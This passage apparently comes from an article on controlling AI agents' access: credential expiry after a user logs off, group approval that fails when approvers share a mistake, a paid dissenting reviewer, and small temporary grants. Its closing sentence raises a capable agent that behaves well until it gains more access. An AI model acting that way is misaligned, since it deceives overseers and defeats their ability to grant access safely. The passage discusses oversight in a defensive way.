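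Similar confusion can arise when an agent keeps running after the user who authorised it has logged off. The Consensus asks organisations to decide whether the agent's credentials then expire, pass to someone else or need new approval. It is guidance, not law, and notes that least privilege isn't yet an enforceable regulation.

### When everyone makes the same mistake

All these methods work best when at least one person can recognise a bad decision to grant access. If OpenAI had needed five people to approve the premature restart of its tests before the Hugging Face incident, all five might have agreed in good faith after reading the same report from the engineers. A public log and an audit would then have shown that the decision was properly approved.

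The company has a better chance of catching such mistakes if it pays one of the five to look for reasons to refuse and gives that person time to run separate tests. It can also start with a small, temporary grant of access and extend it only after seeing the results. This limits the loss if a payment agent misbehaves, but it protects much less when a single use could do irreversible harm, or when a capable agent might behave well until it has more access.
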